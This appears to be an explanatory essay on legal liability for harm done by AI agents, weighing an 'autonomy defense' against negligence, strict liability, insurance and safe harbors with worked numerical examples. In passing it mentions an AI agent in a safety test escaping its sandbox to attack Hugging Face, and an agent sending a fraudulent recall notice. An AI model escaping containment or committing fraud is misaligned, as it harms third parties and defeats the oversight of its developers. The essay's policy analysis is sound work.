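But Ferguson has also defended toolmakers. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented. He argued that a company doesn't break the law merely by selling a tool that has legitimate uses but that some customers might use to deceive people. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

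The two positions are consistent. Rytr's customers would have decided whether to post fake reviews. The Hugging Face attack involved no dishonest customer, since OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran it on its own systems. The Rytr dissent would help a developer more if a customer had ordered the agent to hack someone.

The FTC doesn't need to prove intent either. It can treat a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers had broken into a hotel company's computers three times and stolen guests' card details, and a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the company for its poor security. The hackers' deliberate choices did not protect Wyndham, so OpenAI seems unlikely to be protected by the choices of its own agents. The FTC would find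 it harder to show that consumers, rather than only Hugging Face, suffered substantial harm.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing, stated his preferred rule as "if you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, that rule would impose strict liability for everything an agent does. Hawley also has a bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has proposed the CLAIM Act. Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

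Ohm suggested to the senators a narrower rule than Hawley's, with strict liability for cases in which agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. He told Liu that a clear statute would be better than years of "confusing case law". Under his threshold, developers would not be strictly liable for every minor error. It would also leave out the laptop dealer, and might leave out Hugging Face, unless a court decided that a website where developers share AI models is critical infrastructure. For both, the ordinary claim would still be negligence.

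Some senators worried that stricter rules would slow American companies while China's carried on. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. They were mostly discussing limits on development. Liability is milder because it lets a company continue as long as it pays for the harm it does.

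A more specific objection is that OpenAI was running a safety test, and companies that must pay for whatever goes wrong in such tests may run fewer of them and know less about the models they release. This would be a serious problem if the rule covered only testing. If it also covered harm after release, skipping a test would save a developer little, because an agent that would have escaped from the sandbox might do more damage once a customer was using it. Developers would have reason to keep testing and to pay for a better sandbox.

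## What an autonomy defense would reward

If companies could escape liability by blaming their AI systems, they would pay for fewer accidents and gain less from preventing them. Economic theory suggests they would take less care as a result, but nobody can measure how much less, because no court or legislature seems to have accepted the defense. An example with invented numbers shows that even a defense that usually fails could change developers' decisions.

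### Care and activity

Steven Shavell, who also wrote the analysis of driverless cars, developed much of the economic theory of accident law. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver chooses how carefully to drive and how many miles, and both choices affect the risk to pedestrians.

Negligence and strict liability both give a driver a reason to be careful. But under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so she may drive on a whim without considering the danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability she pays for those accidents too, so she drives only when the trip is worth the risk. For an AI developer, care includes testing, monitoring and having people approve risky actions, while the choice of whether and how much to drive corresponds to choices that include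 whether to release an agent at all and how many copies to run.

Liability matters less when the victims are customers who know how dangerous each seller is, because they consider that risk along with the price. That doesn't help strangers such as the laptop dealer.

In Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that would cost victims *L* happens with probability *p(x)*, so the total expected cost to society is *x + p(x)L*. A strictly liable company that can pay in full faces this same cost, so it keeps spending until the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. If the law made it pay only a share *s* of the harm, it would minimize *x + s·p(x)L* and spend too little on care. With a share of one half, it would reject any precaution that prevented less than two dollars of expected harm per dollar spent.

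### When dropping oversight becomes cheaper

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent that pays invoices for thousands of businesses. A serious failure would cost outsiders $100 million, and without oversight there is a 2% chance of one each year. For $1 million a year, the developer can have staff check unusual payments before they go out, which lowers the chance to 0.5%.

Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Oversight lowers expected harm from $2 million a year to $0.5 million. This saves $1.5 million, and oversight costs $1 million, so it is worth buying. A fully liable developer will buy it, because the developer's own expected cost is $1.5 million with oversight and $2 million without.

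An autonomy defense could cut liability by the same proportion for every design, on the grounds that all such agents act on their own. Or it could apply only to systems that nobody supervises. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost in each case.

| Rule | With oversight | Without oversight | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $1m + $0.5m = $1.5m | $2m | Oversight |
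| Liability cut to 80% for every design | $1m + $0.4m = $1.4m | $1.6m | Oversight |
| Liability cut to 50% for every design | $1m + $0.25m = $1.25m | $1m | No oversight |
| Defense for unsupervised systems only, succeeding 20% of the time | $1.5m | $1.6m | Oversight |
| Defense for unsupervised systems only, succeeding 50% of the time | $1.5m | $1m | No oversight |

Reducing liability for every design weakens developers' incentive to take care. Oversight prevents $1.5 million of harm, but a developer that pays for only a share *s* of the harm saves just 1.5*s* million dollars. It will spend $1 million on oversight only if 1.5*s* is greater than 1, so *s* must be above two-thirds.

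A defense for unsupervised systems only is worse because it rewards the developer for removing supervision. If the defense succeeds with probability *q*, expected liability without oversight is 2(1 − *q*) million dollars, while the cost with oversight stays at $1.5 million. Dropping oversight is therefore cheaper whenever *q* is above 25%.

If oversight were free, a developer would still use it under a general cut in liability, since preventing harm would save it something. But if only unsupervised systems could use the defense and it succeeded more than 75% of the time, the developer would save money by switching oversight off. A real defense would probably work more like the second rule, because a company whose staff approved every payment could hardly argue that its agent had acted alone.

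The example leaves out the developer's reputation. If liability fell to 50% for every design, the developer would still buy oversight if each accident also cost it more than about $16.7 million in lost business. If instead unsupervised systems had a defense that worked half the time, that figure would be $33.3 million. Some developers have that much to lose. But customers may not care much when the victims are strangers, and Akey and Appel's pollution study suggests that companies can take less care when they gain protection from liability.

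### Release decisions, logs and labels

Suppose the invoice agent is worth $1.2 million a year to the developer and its customers, and the developer can charge them the full amount. The agent shouldn't be on the market, because even with oversight it costs society $1.5 million a year. A fully liable developer would lose $300,000 a year on it and so wouldn't release it. With an autonomy defense that worked half the time, the developer could release the agent without oversight. The agent would then cause $2 million a year in expected harm, but the developer would expect to pay only $1 million in damages and would make $200,000. Society would lose $800,000 a year.

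Under ordinary negligence, the developer would also put the agent on the market if courts looked only at oversight, which is Shavell's point about activity. The developer would spend the $1 million, owe nothing for the remaining accidents and make $200,000, while society lost $300,000. That loss is still smaller than under the autonomy defense.

Any liability gives a company some incentive to keep poor records. If good logs raise a victim's chance of proving the case from 60% to 90%, they add $150,000 a year to the expected damages for the supervised agent. An autonomy defense would strengthen that incentive, because logs might show that an employee had approved a payment or ignored a warning, and the developer could then no longer claim that the agent had acted alone.

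How a developer releases a model also affects the evidence available to victims. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a company can log how customers use a model on its own servers. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. A company may therefore face fewer successful claims after choosing the riskier form of release. Yao's proposal to let courts treat missing logs as evidence against whoever controlled them would help less with downloaded models, because the developer never had the logs.

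A defense would also change how companies describe their products. Carmakers can gain by calling a system driver assistance, but AI developers with an autonomy defense would want to call their systems autonomous. They could write in their terms of service that the agent "exercises independent judgment", and describe approval screens as optional suggestions. If the new wording gave the supervised invoice agent a 25% chance of qualifying for the defense, it would save the developer $125,000 a year without preventing any accidents.

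### Companies that can't pay

In Shavell's 1986 example of a judgment-proof defendant, a company with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. It may take too little care and may do things it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

The invoice developer would buy oversight under strict liability only if it had more than about $66.7 million to lose, because 1.5% of a smaller sum is less than $1 million. Negligence does better, lowering the threshold to $50 million, because a developer that buys oversight has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, while one that skips it risks its assets in 2% of years. A developer with $60 million would therefore be careful under negligence but not under strict liability. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) reaches the opposite result when care costs money, whereas Shavell's model treats care as effort. In the invoice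 example, negligence does better under either assumption.

A critic might say that full liability is pointless for the worst disasters, since no company could pay for them. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable option and $1 trillion under the other. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the less harmful option, because either disaster would bankrupt it. A company that has already caused ruinous harm may also take bigger risks while it waits for the judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive.

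This is a good argument for safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong, but not for an autonomy defense, which would mainly weaken the incentives of companies that can pay. A developer with $40 million behaves the same whether it owes $100 million or $50 million, because it can't pay either. But one with $80 million would buy oversight under full liability and stop if the defense cut its liability to $50 million.

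### Behavior that nobody can control

Developers may not know how to prevent some kinds of harm. If oversight cost $1 million and left the chance of a failure unchanged at 2%, no liability rule could make it worth buying. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, accepts that when developers have no affordable way to avoid a harm, strict liability only penalizes them and doesn't lead them to use better information about safety.

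But the penalty still affects whether developers release the system, and it gives them a reason to look for a way to control it. Choi adds that the developer is probably still responsible for releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls.

Courts can treat releasing a product as careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan cites the case and expects courts to reason similarly about AI. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behavior, and he found no lawsuit over such behavior in which a developer had argued this. Developers had instead said that they took reasonable precautions.

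### Useful products and small developers

Full liability can keep useful products off the market. Suppose the invoice agent also provides $500,000 a year in benefits to people who don't pay for it, perhaps small suppliers who get their money sooner. Its total value is then $1.7 million, more than the $1.5 million it costs society with oversight. A fully liable developer still won't release it, because the developer can charge for only $1.2 million of that value.

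Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for general-purpose AI. If a developer has to pay whenever someone harms themselves using its model's answer about medicine doses, the developer may make the model refuse too many honest questions. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, adds that early versions of a technology may bring later benefits that developers can't yet charge for.

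Economists often answer that the government should subsidize the benefit and leave the liability in place. But a general subsidy would not stop a model from refusing questions about medicine, and Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators could design a payment for each useful answer. This seems right, and it is a reason to limit liability for some activities that benefit strangers. But whether strangers benefit has little to do with autonomy. A simple medical search tool may help many people who never pay for it, while a highly autonomous sales agent may help only its owner.

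AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) raises another concern, that large companies have compliance teams to handle different rules in every state and small ones don't. A uniform national rule would reduce that burden, but an autonomy defense might increase it, because companies would have to argue about how autonomous each system was and the largest could afford the best experts. A small company also has less to lose from a huge judgment, so strict liability can understate its costs and give it an advantage over a richer competitor.

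### Sharing responsibility with deployers

Users and deployers need a reason to be careful too. Herbosch argues that if a doctor knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway, holding only the developer responsible makes little sense. He would hold users accountable according to how well they could understand the risks.

Dividing the damages in fixed shares can leave both sides with too little incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a large business that uses the invoice agent could spend $200,000 a year on its own checks and cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.2%. The checks would prevent $300,000 of harm, but the business will pay for them only if it bears more than two-thirds of the damages. The developer will also buy oversight only if it bears more than two-thirds, and the shares can't add up to more than 100%.

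A negligence rule would give both companies a reason to act, because each would be liable for the whole harm if it skipped its own precaution. But victims would bear the losses from accidents that happen when both companies have been careful, here an expected $200,000 a year. Shavell proved in 1980, for a similar problem, that no rule based only on care and harm can make both injurers and victims choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss.

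### When more autonomy is safer

Human approval can make a system worse. People get tired, approve messages without reading them and interrupt software at the wrong moment. If a new version of the invoice agent had a 0.3% chance of failing when it worked alone and a 0.5% chance when staff intervened, the developer should let it work alone.

Under full liability, the developer would expect to pay $300,000 in damages for the autonomous version and $1.5 million for the supervised one, so it would choose the autonomous version, which is safer, even without a special defense.

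However, if developers are strictly liable for autonomous systems but liable only for negligence with supervised ones, they could choose supervision even when autonomy is safer. Suppose supervision cost only $200,000 a year. A developer that supervised the agent would pay that sum and owe nothing for the remaining $500,000 in accidents. If it let the agent work alone, it would expect to pay $300,000. It would choose supervision, even though this would cost society $700,000 a year instead of $300,000. Legislators who want liability to rise with autonomy should therefore tie liability to danger, because more autonomous systems aren't always more dangerous.

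### Alternatives to an autonomy defense

Several proposals try to solve the problems of proof, insolvency and lost benefits without excusing a developer because its system acted alone. They differ in how they treat increasing autonomy.

| Approach | Developer's liability as autonomy rises |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Depends on the risk; more dangerous systems require more care |
| Strict liability with punitive damages for near-misses | Stays full, and can exceed the actual harm if the accident reveals a risk of disaster |
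| Contracts in place of lawsuits | Whatever the contract provides |
| Compulsory insurance | Stays the same, but premiums rise if the system is riskier |
| Safe harbor tied to oversight | Low while approved oversight is in place, full without it |
| Legal duties for AI systems | Stays with the developer and may become easier to prove |
| Assets for AI systems | Could fall if the system pays instead |

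Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, with changes that make it easier for victims to sue over economic harm and to prove carelessness. A 2023 decision by New York's highest court, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, supports part of this. The court let a charity sue an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had committed fraud, even though the charity's loss was purely financial. The bank allegedly had reason to know that the employee might defraud someone. The laptop dealer could argue that a developer is even closer to the fraud than an employer, because it made the agent rather than merely hiring it.

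Under negligence law, victims can still go uncompensated if they can't prove that better care would have prevented their harm. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice that compensates patients for losing a chance of recovery. If proper testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing the fake recall notice, the dealer would receive 40% of the $50,000, or $20,000. Under the ordinary rule, the dealer would receive nothing, because testing probably would not have prevented the notice.

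Ramakrishnan also worries that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, since their findings could help plaintiffs. He suggests that legislators consider extra damages against developers that fail to investigate harms, disclose them, or hire independent evaluators. But he doubts that liability alone is enough, and wants the government to require safety work in advance.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues for strict liability because, as Ramakrishnan describes his argument, negligence focuses too much on missing precautions. If no known precaution could have stopped a harmful behavior, a court may find that the developer did nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release the model can itself be negligent. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove negligence, but it would be difficult to persuade judges to impose it under current law.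 Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. He considers the second condition a mistake. If courts keep it, strict liability will become harder to impose as powerful agents become more common.

Weil would also use punitive damages to deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and its system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than $10 billion. Now suppose there is also a 1-in-50 chance each year of a small accident with the same cause. If a court added $4.95 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected loss would rise by the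 missing $99 million a year, and it would have enough money to pay the damages.

The method depends on probabilities that nobody knows very well, and lawyers would argue about which small accidents were warnings of large ones. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, although judges may consider harm that could have occurred. Weil's idea would therefore probably need careful legislation. It fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the actual damage may be less than similar agents could cause elsewhere.

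Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the White House, is more skeptical of tort law. In early 2025 he warned that expanding it could bring software innovation to a halt, and he expected judges and juries to extend liability without a vote by legislators. But he did not think defending the status quo would work. Among other things, he suggested that AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk of each use. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. Developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits.

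This could work well between a developer and its customers, who can compare terms and prices. It is less suitable for strangers. Ball would let the contracts provide compensation for third parties, but the laptop dealer would have no say in the amount. Legislators would have to set a minimum, and if they set it at the full loss, the contract would have much the same effect as liability. Ball did not expect contracts to deal with catastrophes, and suggested shared insurance or technical standards for those.

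Compulsory insurance deals more directly with companies that can't pay. Shavell's 1986 model explains why many of them won't buy it voluntarily. If the company with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear itself. If the law required the invoice developer to buy full cover, a fair premium would be $2 million without oversight and $0.5 million with it. Even a start-up with almost no money would then save $1.5 million in premiums by spending $1 million on oversight.

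This works only if the insurer can see whether the oversight is real. Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that mandatory insurance can reduce care when insurers can't observe it. A company with $80 million would buy oversight if uninsured, but would drop it once insured if every developer paid the same premium. The requirement could also keep some useful small companies out of the market. And insurance can't restore the incentive to buy oversight under an autonomy defense. If the defense halved liability for every design, it would halve premiums too, so oversight would save only $750,000 and no longer be worth buying.

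A safe harbor could reverse the reward for removing supervision. If the developer owed nothing while it kept approved oversight in place, it would spend $1 million instead of expecting to pay $2 million. This resembles a negligence rule, except that the developer knows in advance what it has to do. But it would have no financial reason to do more. If another $50,000 could cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.3%, it would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, but the developer would save nothing. A partial safe harbor, such as protection from punitive damages only, would leave it some incentive. Legislators could also require the oversight directly, and evidence on gun-storage laws suggests that specific duties can work.

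Other proposals start from the AI system's own conduct. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, Ramakrishnan, and two other scholars propose designing AI agents to obey the law. An agent could have legal duties without legal rights, and would have to refuse an instruction to commit fraud. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, if an agent seriously broke the law anyway, a jury could infer that the developer had been careless.

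A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S0358, takes a similar approach but is stricter. According to AI Frontiers, it would make developers of covered models liable for injuries to non-users if the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human. Courts would presume that the AI had the necessary state of mind unless the developer showed otherwise. In a case like the laptop dealer's, the agent's apparent intent would count against the developer instead of excusing it.

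Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, would go further and give advanced AI systems some rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts, mainly to avoid conflict between humans and AI systems that have their own goals. A system that could trade and keep what it earned would benefit from cooperating with people and risk losing those benefits if it attacked them. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a technical version in which agents hold cryptocurrency and stake their reputations when they borrow.

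Such a system might eventually be able to pay for harm it caused. But damages would deter it only if it cared about losing money and could change its behavior to avoid losing it. Until then, its developer would have a reason to give it as little money as possible. If the invoice agent owned $2 million and its developer were no longer liable, victims could collect at most $2 million instead of $100 million. Even if the developer had supplied all of the agent's money, it would expect to lose only $40,000 a year without oversight, so it would have no financial reason to spend $1 million on preventing the harm. Keeping the developer liable for whatever the agent couldn't pay would avoid this problem.
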